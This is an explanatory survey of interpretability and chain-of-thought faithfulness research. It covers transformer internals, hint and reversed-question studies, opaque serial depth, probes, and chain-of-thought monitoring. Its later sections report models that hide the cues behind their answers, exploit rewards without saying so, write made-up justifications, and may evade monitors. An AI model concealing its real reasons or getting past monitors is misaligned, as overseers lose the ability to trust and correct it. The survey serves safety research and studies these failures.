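# Can internal features of neural networks reveal computation that text outputs do not?

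## What a language model computes and what it writes

A language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In between, it computes on long lists of numbers that people can't interpret just by looking at them. Interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers represent. A more ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, aims to recover the steps of the computation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

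Most people never examine the numbers a language model computes, because its text seems to be enough. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer and will explain an answer if asked, so it is tempting to treat that text as a record of the computation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on written reasoning from 2024 and 2025, and found that about 22% based a method or a safety argument on this assumption. Whether that is justified depends on how much the text can differ from the computation, and on whether anyone can interpret the numbers well enough to tell.

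### One prompt through the network

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, first splits a prompt into tokens. The prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" becomes eight tokens if each word is one token. The network looks up each token in a table and gets a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. In the 8-billion-parameter model that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes, each vector has 4,096 numbers, the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and the network has 32 layers.

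There are now eight vectors, one per position. The vector at "Dallas" holds little more than the identity of the word, and the vector at "is" holds nothing about Dallas. Each position has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its result back, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and the results of the layers so far. An activation is the list of numbers that the network holds at one layer and one position while it runs.

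Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, one attention head (a layer has many, working in parallel) adds to position $i$ the vector

$$W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j .$$

The matrix $W_V$ determines what the head copies from each position, the weight $A_{ij}$ determines how much position $i$ takes from position $j$, and $W_O$ determines how the head adds the result to the stream. The head computes the weights $A_{ij}$ from the vectors, so how much information moves between positions depends on the prompt. Each position can take information only from itself and earlier positions. Only attention can carry information about "Dallas" to "is", where the network must produce its answer.

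The other part of the layer, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It passes the position's vector through many simple units called neurons (14,336 per layer in the Llama model) and adds the result to that vector.

After the last layer, a final matrix multiplies the vector at "is" and gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. The model turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

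Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave this prompt to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and it answered "Austin". This is a two-hop question: the answer needs an intermediate fact, that Dallas is in Texas, which appears neither in the prompt nor in the reply. From the word "Austin" alone a reader can't tell whether the network went through Texas or had memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. (Their tracing found evidence of both routes at once.)

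### Features and circuits

Anyone who has the network can easily record its activations, but it is hard to know what they mean. Looking at the 4,096 numbers one at a time is a poor way to start, because no single coordinate of the residual stream is special. Elhage and colleagues point out that the model would behave exactly the same if one rotated the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it.

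Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that each stand for one property, such as "Texas" or "the sum ends in 5". They measure how strongly a direction is present by taking its dot product with the activation. A circuit is a set of features or components, with their connections, that carries out one computation.

The terms "feature" and "circuit" come from work on images. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They proposed that features are its fundamental units and that weights connect them into circuits. They called these claims speculative, but they had worked through some cases in detail. One was a family of curve detectors, each responding to curves at a different angle. When they rotated an image, one detector's response gradually faded as the next one's grew.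 They then set the weights by hand, based on their account of how the detectors worked, and the handmade version closely mimicked the original. Another circuit detected left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two separate pathways, which inhibited each other and later merged into a detector that responded to heads facing either way.

A third claim, that similar features and circuits form in different networks, rested on evidence the researchers acknowledged was anecdotal. Individual neurons also did not always correspond to single features. One neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In another case, one layer had a dedicated car detector, but the next layer spread the car feature across neurons that mostly detected dogs, an arrangement the researchers called superposition.

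Elhage and colleagues extended the programme to language models the following year. They studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, whereas GPT-3 had 96 layers, and reported much less success with MLPs. By 2025 Lindsey and colleagues were applying successor methods to a commercial model, but they still described features as units they "hypothesize" and wrote that the notion of a feature "remains fuzzy". It is therefore still a working assumption that features are the units and that circuits connect them.

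Explanations based on features can be tested by intervention, which means changing an activation during a run and observing the effect on the output. If a direction represents Texas when the model works out the capital of the state containing Dallas, replacing it with the California direction should change the output from "Austin" to "Sacramento". An explanation that fails such a test is wrong, even if its feature labels look sensible.

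### Faithful, plausible and accurate

A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model is given a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. It writes that the hypotenuse is 13, then adds the sides and answers 30. This writing can be part of the computation. A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited number of sequential steps in one forward pass. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that writing down an intermediate result lets later passes continue from it. This is the best reason to expect a chain of thought to be informative, but it doesn't guarantee that the model used what it wrote.

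An explanation is faithful if it correctly states what caused the output it explains. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They argued that people shouldn't judge faithfulness, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model. They also imagined a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation would make them doubt the model, but none of the highlights would reflect how the model decided.

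An explanation can also be accurate about the world without describing how the model reached its answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) illustrates this with a chain of three expressions. The model receives the first and writes the other two. Comparing the chain with the correct one shows only that it is consistent. Testing whether the third expression came from the second requires changing the second and checking whether the third changes. In the triangle example, we could change the written 13 to 14 and let the model continue. If it answers 31, it is using the written step. If it still answers 30, the answer came from somewhere else. Conversely, a false explanation can be faithful, as when a model writes "Dallas is in Oklahoma, so the capital is Oklahoma City" and did get its answer that way.

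Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought: each step must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the account must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. They concede that a model may reason badly, in which case a faithful account of its reasoning would be unsound, yet they still count soundness as a necessary condition. The other three conditions are enough to define "faithful".

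*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a criterion that is easier to measure, which is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This test is useful, but an explanation can pass it and still describe the wrong mechanism. Someone who believes that a model adds by carrying digits will correctly predict its answer to 47 + 28, even if the model adds in some other way.

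*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) argues that every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, because nobody observes the decision process directly. Researchers can inspect every number in the network, but they can't directly see which of them amount to the reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg drew the practical conclusion that faithfulness should be judged by degree, and called the strict version a "unicorn".

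### How much room there is inside

Counting bits gives a crude upper limit on how much a model's text could leave out. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits. An activation of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold up to $4{,}096 \times 16 = 65{,}536$ bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison with a smaller vector and gives about 15 bits for the token and 40,960 for the vector.

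The larger figure measures storage capacity. It counts every state the vector could be in, though most of those states may never occur or make any difference. The information the vector carries about a short prompt is limited by the number of possible prompts. There are $10^{40}$ possible prompts of eight tokens, the length of the Dallas prompt, and with the weights fixed, each produces one particular activation at the last position. Picking out one of $10^{40}$ prompts takes about 133 bits, so the activation can't carry more than that about which prompt was given.

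In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a vector's capacity a language model can use. They froze a model's weights, placed one adjustable vector in front of its input and tuned that vector until the model reproduced a chosen text. Llama-3.1-8B could regenerate up to 1,568 tokens from a single vector, compared with a nominal limit of about 3,860 for a vector of that size. The model would have guessed some tokens correctly without the vector, which added about 1,090 correct tokens for passages from books and about 620 for strings of random words.

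That is still a lot to get out of one vector. But Kuratov and colleagues had to search for a separate vector for each text, and their experiment gives no evidence that activations in ordinary use hold as much information. They report that networks trained to compress text into vectors can store only about ten tokens per vector without loss.

More careful versions of the calculation count only the bits per number that survive noise. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) do this in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*. They add that text also carries much less information than its theoretical maximum, because grammar and meaning rule out most sequences of tokens. They also warn that activations may hold noise and spurious correlations alongside useful computation. According to *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), how much information is usable in practice depends on how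 well one network encodes it and how well the other can use it.

One token can't carry the whole state that produced it, but a chain of thought of 4,000 tokens can nominally hold as many bits as one activation. Comparing bit counts therefore doesn't show that written reasoning must leave out anything that matters.

### Three kinds of gap

The text may omit a step. For example, a model may answer "Austin" without mentioning Texas, which is harmless for most purposes. Barez and colleagues say that a chain of thought need not put every internal computation into words. An omission becomes serious when the omitted information determined the answer, for instance when the model followed a hint in the prompt and never mentioned it. A follow-up question may reveal the omitted information. An investigator can also remove the hint and see whether the answer changes, which requires no access to the network's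 internals.

The text may instead misdescribe a step. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and then asked how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Their tracing showed one pathway estimating the sum while another computed its last digit, 5. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception in language models, classifies explanations that don't reflect the actual processing as fabrication, which it distinguishes from omission. Barez and colleagues treat the addition example as an incomplete account and label such cases "lossy, not false". That seems too lenient, because the model wrote that it had carried the 1, and the tracing found no such step. But they are surely right that only methods that look inside the network will catch an account like this one, which is coherent and contains no arithmetical error.

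Alternatively, the model may be unable to report the step. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but acquires the circuits that do the adding through a different process. Its explanation therefore may not match how it adds.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers split the model's internal representation of each concept into a part tied to words the model is disposed to write and a remainder. The word-tied part made up a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance in a concept's representation. They then had the model think of, for example, a sport, and swapped in a different one before it answered. The substitute was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the word-tied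 part, but in only 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength.

Most of the network's information about a concept therefore seems to have little influence on what it reports. The exact share is uncertain because the basic method detects only concepts whose names are single tokens. Asking the model about a step that has little influence on its reports is unlikely to help, so an investigator has to infer the step from behaviour or look for it in the activations.

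## How written reasoning departs from the computation

### Why the two need not match

No stage of a language model's training directly teaches it to describe its own computation. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights to lower its error in predicting text that people wrote. Any circuit that produces the right digits of a sum lowers this error, and so does predicting how people explain sums. This error doesn't depend on whether the explanation matches the circuit that does the adding, so the two can differ, as they did for 36 + 59.

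Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, get further training by reinforcement learning. They attempt many problems, and training strengthens whatever they did on the attempts that earned a reward, usually for a correct final answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* that this does not reward correct intermediate steps or stating the real reasons. A chain with an invalid step gets the same reward as a sound one if both end in the right answer.

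Reinforcement learning also pushes written reasoning towards matching the computation. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), it in effect searches for the chains of thought that best help a model reach a rewarded answer. Text can help only if later forward passes use it, so this training favours text that is part of the computation. But useful text may still omit something that influenced the answer without passing through the text. The argument from training therefore shows that nothing guarantees a match between text and computation, but not how often the two differ.

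### How much a model can do without writing

The architecture limits how far written reasoning can depart from the computation. A result that first appears in layer 30 can reach layer 1 only if the model outputs it as a token and the next pass takes that token as input. The model must therefore pass some intermediate results through written text to solve a problem that needs more sequential steps than its layers allow.

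Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) make this argument precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break the network's computation into simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and mark some points in it as readable, including every token the model writes. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations between readable points in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Operations that can run in parallel don't lengthen the chain. For example, adding up 4,096 numbers takes only 12 steps, because the network can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on.

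Strictly, depth is defined by the shallowest way of computing the same function without an enormous number of operations. Without that restriction, a giant lookup table would make any function shallow. Finding the shallowest way is generally intractable, so all published figures are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version, so the bound is only 2.6 times higher for a model with 27 times as many parameters.

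Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rule of thumb for a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of $d$ numbers and a text of $S$ tokens:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\bigl(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\bigr).$$

For the Llama model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, reading about 131,000 tokens, this gives a depth of $32 \times (48 + 17 + 17) = 2{,}624$. This method counts operations differently from that of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so the figure isn't comparable with those for Gemma 3. Doubling the length of the text adds only 32 to the depth, while doubling the number of layers doubles it. By the same measure, no open-weight reasoning model exceeds 17,000, and depth has grown slowly over the years.

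Other architectures could quickly increase this depth. In latent reasoning, the network feeds its activations back into itself instead of writing a token, so the total depth is the depth of one pass times the number of passes. A thousand such steps would increase the Llama model's depth from 2,624 to about 2.6 million. A looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it writes anything, has a depth between the two.

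The answer also depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, produces text by revising it over repeated steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the model's opaque depth at up to 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people can't read the intermediate states, and at 1.1 times if they can. The larger figure assumes 48 steps, but the model normally takes 12 to 16.

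Some theory supports the idea that depth matters. Pan and colleagues cite a result that a transformer of fixed depth can't solve problems whose serial steps grow with the size of the input, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. Such results depend on widely believed conjectures about computation. They also concern inputs of unlimited size, and don't provide a threshold at which a particular model must start writing out its steps.

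A few thousand sequential operations are enough to answer many ordinary questions, and the depth argument holds even if the written text is illegible. Sheffield and colleagues count a garbled chain of thought as readable in their measure because they want a number that a developer can calculate before training.

A model can also do more parallel work without writing anything informative. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on synthetic tasks such as multiplying four-digit numbers, with no chain of thought allowed. They inserted the same meaningless filler before the answer to every question, and many of the models did better, by up to 13 percentage points. The filler gives the network more positions to work in, but it doesn't get around the depth limit, because fixed text can't carry a result from a late layer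 back to an early one. Extra computation on the question doesn't fully explain the gain, which persisted in one multiplication setting when the researchers kept information about the question from reaching the filler positions.

### Rationalising and computing

A chain of thought can therefore play two roles. The network may have the answer to an easy question before it writes a word, and the chain then justifies that answer. But when a question exceeds its depth, the network needs the text to reach the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, credit this distinction to a 2025 paper by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, who argued that the known cases of misleading reasoning all came from tasks the model could have done without written reasoning, and that the reasoning becomes a reliable guide when the model needs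 it. In the 2025 paper's experiments, tasks that required written reasoning gave perfect or nearly perfect results.

If this is right, unfaithful chains of thought matter much less for safety, at least for misbehaviour that takes long planning. It also becomes important to know whether the model needs the written reasoning to reach its answer in a given case. The usual test is to make the model answer immediately and see whether it reaches the same answer.

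A rationalisation can accurately describe how a model reached its answer. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model may work out "Austin" by way of Texas in a single pass and then write that Dallas is in Texas, which is true and was the reason for its answer. Lanham and colleagues note in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) that reasoning can be faithful or unfaithful whether it is produced before or after the conclusion, though there are fewer ways for it to be unfaithful if it comes first.

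### Planted hints

In the most common test of written reasoning, the experimenter changes the prompt to push the model towards a particular answer, for instance by adding a hint. If the answer changes and the chain of thought never mentions the hint, the reasoning left out a cause of the answer.

In a 2023 study that Barez and colleagues recount, Turpin and colleagues rearranged the multiple-choice options in the prompt's examples so that the correct one always had the same letter, say B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which are now very old models, often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and wrote detailed arguments for that answer without mentioning the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

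In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six kinds of hint to questions from the standard tests MMLU and GPQA. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains that omitted the hint were longer on average, so length does not indicate candour. In a separate experiment, models were trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, and their chains mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises these results and repeats the design on newer models.

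Young ran 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, with and without the same six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 of them. The share of these cases in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Rates were lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and for those that gave the user's opinion (53.9%). Young had expected the lowest rates for hints hidden in metadata or in code that appeared to grade the answer.

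These percentages are uncertain because they depend on a judgment about what counts as acknowledging a hint. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that gave the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. A chain that says "the user suggests C, but let me check" and then settles on C could reasonably count as acknowledging the hint or not. I would not rank two models on this evidence if their rates differed by ten points.

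In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the influence in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answers will miss most of them. Young's conclusion that models recognise the influence and suppress it in the answer seems too strong, since a final answer is short and leaves out most of what the chain contains.

The same model can acknowledge one kind of hint far more often than another, so no single number can describe how faithful such a model is. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

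### Reversed questions

Planted hints are artificial, and models might leave out causes only when such hints are present. Arcuschin and colleagues instead asked ordinary factual questions in pairs, without hints. For example, they asked whether one film came out later than another, then asked the same question with the films swapped. Exactly one of the two answers should be yes.

In one example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs, reasoning correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs, typically arguing that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents. Either argument looks passable by itself, but together they suggest that something other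 than the geography favoured "no".

The full experiment used 4,834 pairs and 15 models, with ten responses to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy had to differ by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions. Its answers to the group of questions containing the pair had to lean at least 5% towards yes or no. The model also had to do worse on the version whose correct answer went against that lean.

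| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pretraining only | 3.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

All of these models are at least a year old. The reasoning models had the fewest unfaithful pairs, and the 0.04% rate is two pairs out of 4,834. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had slightly more unfaithful pairs with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking than with a smaller limit. On some questions, the shorter reasoning included a statement that the model lacked the information, while the longer reasoning contained made-up reasons for a yes or a no.

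The low rates are hard to interpret because some of the question pairs may still be ambiguous. An earlier version of the experiment gave rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, which fell to the current rates as the researchers removed ambiguous pairs. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are ambiguous, which is higher than the unfaithful rate for half the models in the table. When they collected more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, about 76% of the unfaithful pairs still counted as unfaithful.

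A more innocent explanation is that changing the wording of a question may change which facts the model recalls, and it may then reason faithfully from the wrong ones. In a median of 52% of unfaithful pairs, the only inconsistency was in the facts, such as two different release dates for the same film. Arcuschin and colleagues think these errors fit the model's answers too well to be chance, but say they haven't settled which causes the other. The evidence of unfaithfulness is stronger in the pairs where the model cited the same facts both times but changed its argument, a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs.

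They also tested proofs on 215 problems from the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition, searching those with correct answers for plainly illogical steps that the model did not acknowledge. One problem asks for which $n$ the equation $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for $n = 1$, tried one example for $n = 2$ that failed, and claimed that after "careful examination of the constraints" there were none for any larger $n$. The answer is right, but the text contains no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model classified the step as invalid. The text does not show whether the network had other grounds for the answer, had memorised it, or had guessed.

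### Cutting and editing the reasoning

A more direct approach is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues cut off chains of thought after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. If it gave the same answer after two sentences as after ten, the last eight sentences probably made no difference. They also inserted mistakes and paraphrased the text. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied greatly between tasks, so this dependence isn't a fixed property of a model.

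A model's own mistakes sometimes show that its answer didn't depend on a written step. Barez and colleagues describe a chain of thought that gives the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, and a few lines later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides without mentioning the change. The answer can't have depended on the written 16, so the network must have got 13 some other way, perhaps by recalculating it from the two sides given in the question.

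Editing tests need careful interpretation because of this kind of repair. If a model's answer stays the same after a mistake is inserted into its reasoning, the model may have computed the answer beforehand, or it may have detected the mistake and worked around it. The test gives the same result in both cases, even though most people would call the second good reasoning.

The clearest evidence that written reasoning reflects the computation comes from arithmetic. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" and trained probes, small classifiers that predict a chosen property from activations, to find out when each value became available inside the network. The models wrote out the steps and got nearly all the answers right. Probes for the final answer were right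 only 18 to 26% of the time before the reasoning began, but 93 to 100% of the time during it. The intermediate value B was partly available beforehand in some models (29 to 67%) and became almost fully available as the models wrote.

After the models had written their reasoning, Kudo and colleagues replaced some of their activations with ones from a run on a different problem. Replacing activations at the written steps could change the final answer, while replacing those at the original question did not, so the models' answers evidently depended on the reasoning they had written.

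The problems were about as favourable to written reasoning as possible, because every value was a single digit and three worked examples in the prompt showed the models which steps to write. The largest model had 34 billion parameters. Kudo and colleagues' result is also consistent with the finding on 36 + 59. That finding concerns how a network does one addition, whereas they tested whether the result of one addition fed into the next. A chain of thought can list the right steps in the right order without revealing how the network carried out any of them.

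### Necessary reasoning that leaves out a cause

Emmons and colleagues hold that when a model needs written reasoning to do a task, that reasoning should also reveal what influenced the model. Bürger and colleagues tested this with tasks that small models can't do without writing out their reasoning. In the main task, Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, had to choose among ten thyroid conditions based on a patient's details and laboratory values. The researchers counted reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis when it had to answer immediately.

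They then deleted one detail, such as the patient's sex, and sampled at least a thousand chains of thought with and without it. Let $p_1$ be the share of correct diagnoses with the detail and $p_0$ the share without it. At least

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

of the correct diagnoses must owe something to the detail. If the model is right in 50% of runs with the patient's sex and 40% without, then $R$ is 20%, and a complete account would mention sex as a reason in at least a fifth of the correct runs.

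$R$ averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone). The written reasoning almost never used either as a reason, although it often began by copying out all the patient's details. An AI judge classified the written reasoning, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

The patient's sex affected the diagnosis mostly by changing what the model wrote. The model could instead have used its written reasoning only for the laboratory values and added the effect of sex in one step at the end. To test this, the researchers took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex, put the sex back into the question, and had the model answer from the old reasoning. The probability of the correct diagnosis moved by only about 7% of the full effect (14% for the thyroxine entry). The text reflected the influence of the patient's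 sex without naming it, and no one could have detected this by reading a single chain.

This is the best evidence against assuming that necessary reasoning is automatically informative. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that a model can't carry out a long, specific piece of reasoning without showing it, because a slight bias spread over many steps is different from a plan that needs many steps of its own. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become informative when the hidden matter requires enough consecutive passes devoted to it, unless training has pushed the model to obscure it. Their largest model had 31 billion parameters, and all the behaviour they studied was harmless.

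### Can a monitor still catch misbehaviour?

Developers mostly want a monitor, usually another language model, to read the chain of thought and detect when something is wrong, which is a more modest goal than full faithfulness. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated. A chain of thought may leave out a lot and still be monitorable for cheating.

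In December 2025 OpenAI published a suite of 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. Some add a hint or make another change to the prompt, then test whether the monitor can tell that it affected the answer. Others use problems with only a few known solution methods and test whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. A third group tests whether the monitor can predict an outcome, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

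Most of the leading models were fairly easy to monitor. Reading the chain of thought worked much better than reading only actions and final answers in almost every setting, and models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. In two large training runs, reinforcement learning caused no serious loss of monitorability. Monitorability was very low on Scruples, a test of whether models reveal that they are going along with the user.

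Model size also affected how easily models could be monitored. OpenAI trained a family of models over a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and compared them at equal ability. A smaller model that reasoned at length could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor, though it took more compute to run. This is expected from the depth argument, since larger models can do more computation per token. However, OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of the middle-sized models was far from the trend.

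Asking the model follow-up questions such as "Did you use the hint in a meaningful way to choose your answer?" also helped the monitor, but less so when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the new chain of thought behind it.

Each kind of evaluation has problems. A hint test can only use questions on which the hint changes the answer, and these differ between models, so two models' scores may be based on different questions. Bürger and colleagues add that such a test can't reliably identify runs in which the hint had no influence, which makes it hard to penalise a monitor for false alarms. Their own score ignores false alarms, so a model could get full marks by citing every detail as a reason. An evaluation based on known solutions will count a valid new one as a failure of monitoring. If a supposedly impossible coding task has an honest solution its designers missed, the evaluation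 will count that solution as undetected cheating. OpenAI itself warns that the tests may be unrealistic and that models may recognise them as tests.

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose system card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. In its safety overview, OpenAI concluded that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, based largely on tests that instructed the model to do so. It also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

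Nobody outside OpenAI knows the cause of the drop. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) covered reports that Astra runs some of its layers repeatedly, as a looped transformer does. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could still be two or three times as deep as they were. They consider greater depth a plausible but unestablished contributor to the drop.

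In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how well models reason without a chain of thought and how far they can control what they write in one. Models that were better at predicting text reasoned better without a chain of thought, as did models with certain changes to the architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase control over the chain of thought. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but expect models to continue to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. This qualifies the reassuring finding on reinforcement learning from a year earlier, although the two studies measured different things.

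### What the text can't settle

All the tests that rely on text can reveal an omitted cause only if someone thinks to vary it, for example by deleting the patient's sex or swapping the two films. Even a positive result applies only to a group of runs. Bürger and colleagues can say that sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, but they can't identify which ones.

These tests also don't identify what the network computed instead. The patient's sex might have changed how Qwen3-8B interpreted the hormone levels, made some diagnoses more likely from the outset, or both. Each possibility would produce the same shift in the answers, with no mention of the effect in the text. Researchers could in principle distinguish these possibilities from the activations, if the network represents the patient's sex at the positions where it interprets the hormone levels and changing that representation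 changes the interpretation.

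## Probes that decode a chosen fact from activations

The simplest way to look for the patient's sex in Qwen3-8B's activations would be to train a probe, as Kudo and colleagues did for the values in their arithmetic problems. To train one, the researcher has to choose the property in advance and have examples in which its value is known.

### Fitting a linear probe

Take an easier property than sex in a medical case: whether a prompt is about a city in Texas. The researcher runs the model on a few thousand prompts, half of them about Texan cities and half about cities elsewhere. For each prompt they record the activation $h$ at a fixed layer and position, and label it $y = 1$ for Texas and $y = 0$ otherwise. A linear probe turns the activation into a probability:

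$$p = \operatorname{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \operatorname{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

The vector $w$ has one weight for each number in the activation, and $b$ is a constant. Fitting the probe means adjusting $w$ and $b$ to make $p$ high for the Texas examples and low for the others. The language model stays unchanged.

Suppose activations had three numbers instead of 4,096, and the probe's current values were $w = (1.2, 0.4, -0.8)$ and $b = -0.6$. A prompt about Dallas gives $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$, so $w \cdot h + b = 2.4 - 0.4 - 0.4 - 0.6 = 1.0$ and $p = 0.73$. A prompt about Atlanta gives $h = (0.5, 1, 1.5)$, a score of $-0.8$ and $p = 0.31$. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies both correctly. For each example, the fitting procedure adds a small multiple of $(y - p)\,h$ to $w$ and the same multiple of $(y - p)$ to $b$. With a multiple of 0.1, one update on the Dallas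 example changes $w$ to about $(1.25, 0.37, -0.79)$ and raises $p$ for that example to 0.76. The procedure repeats this over all the examples until the probe stops improving.

The researcher then tests the probe on new examples. These should be about different cities, since a probe could otherwise just memorise that Dallas counts as Texas. Written reasoning poses the same problem because activations from one chain of thought resemble each other. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, therefore never tested a probe on a chain used to train it.

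Many studies report AUROC (or AUC), which is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. If the positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and the negatives 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

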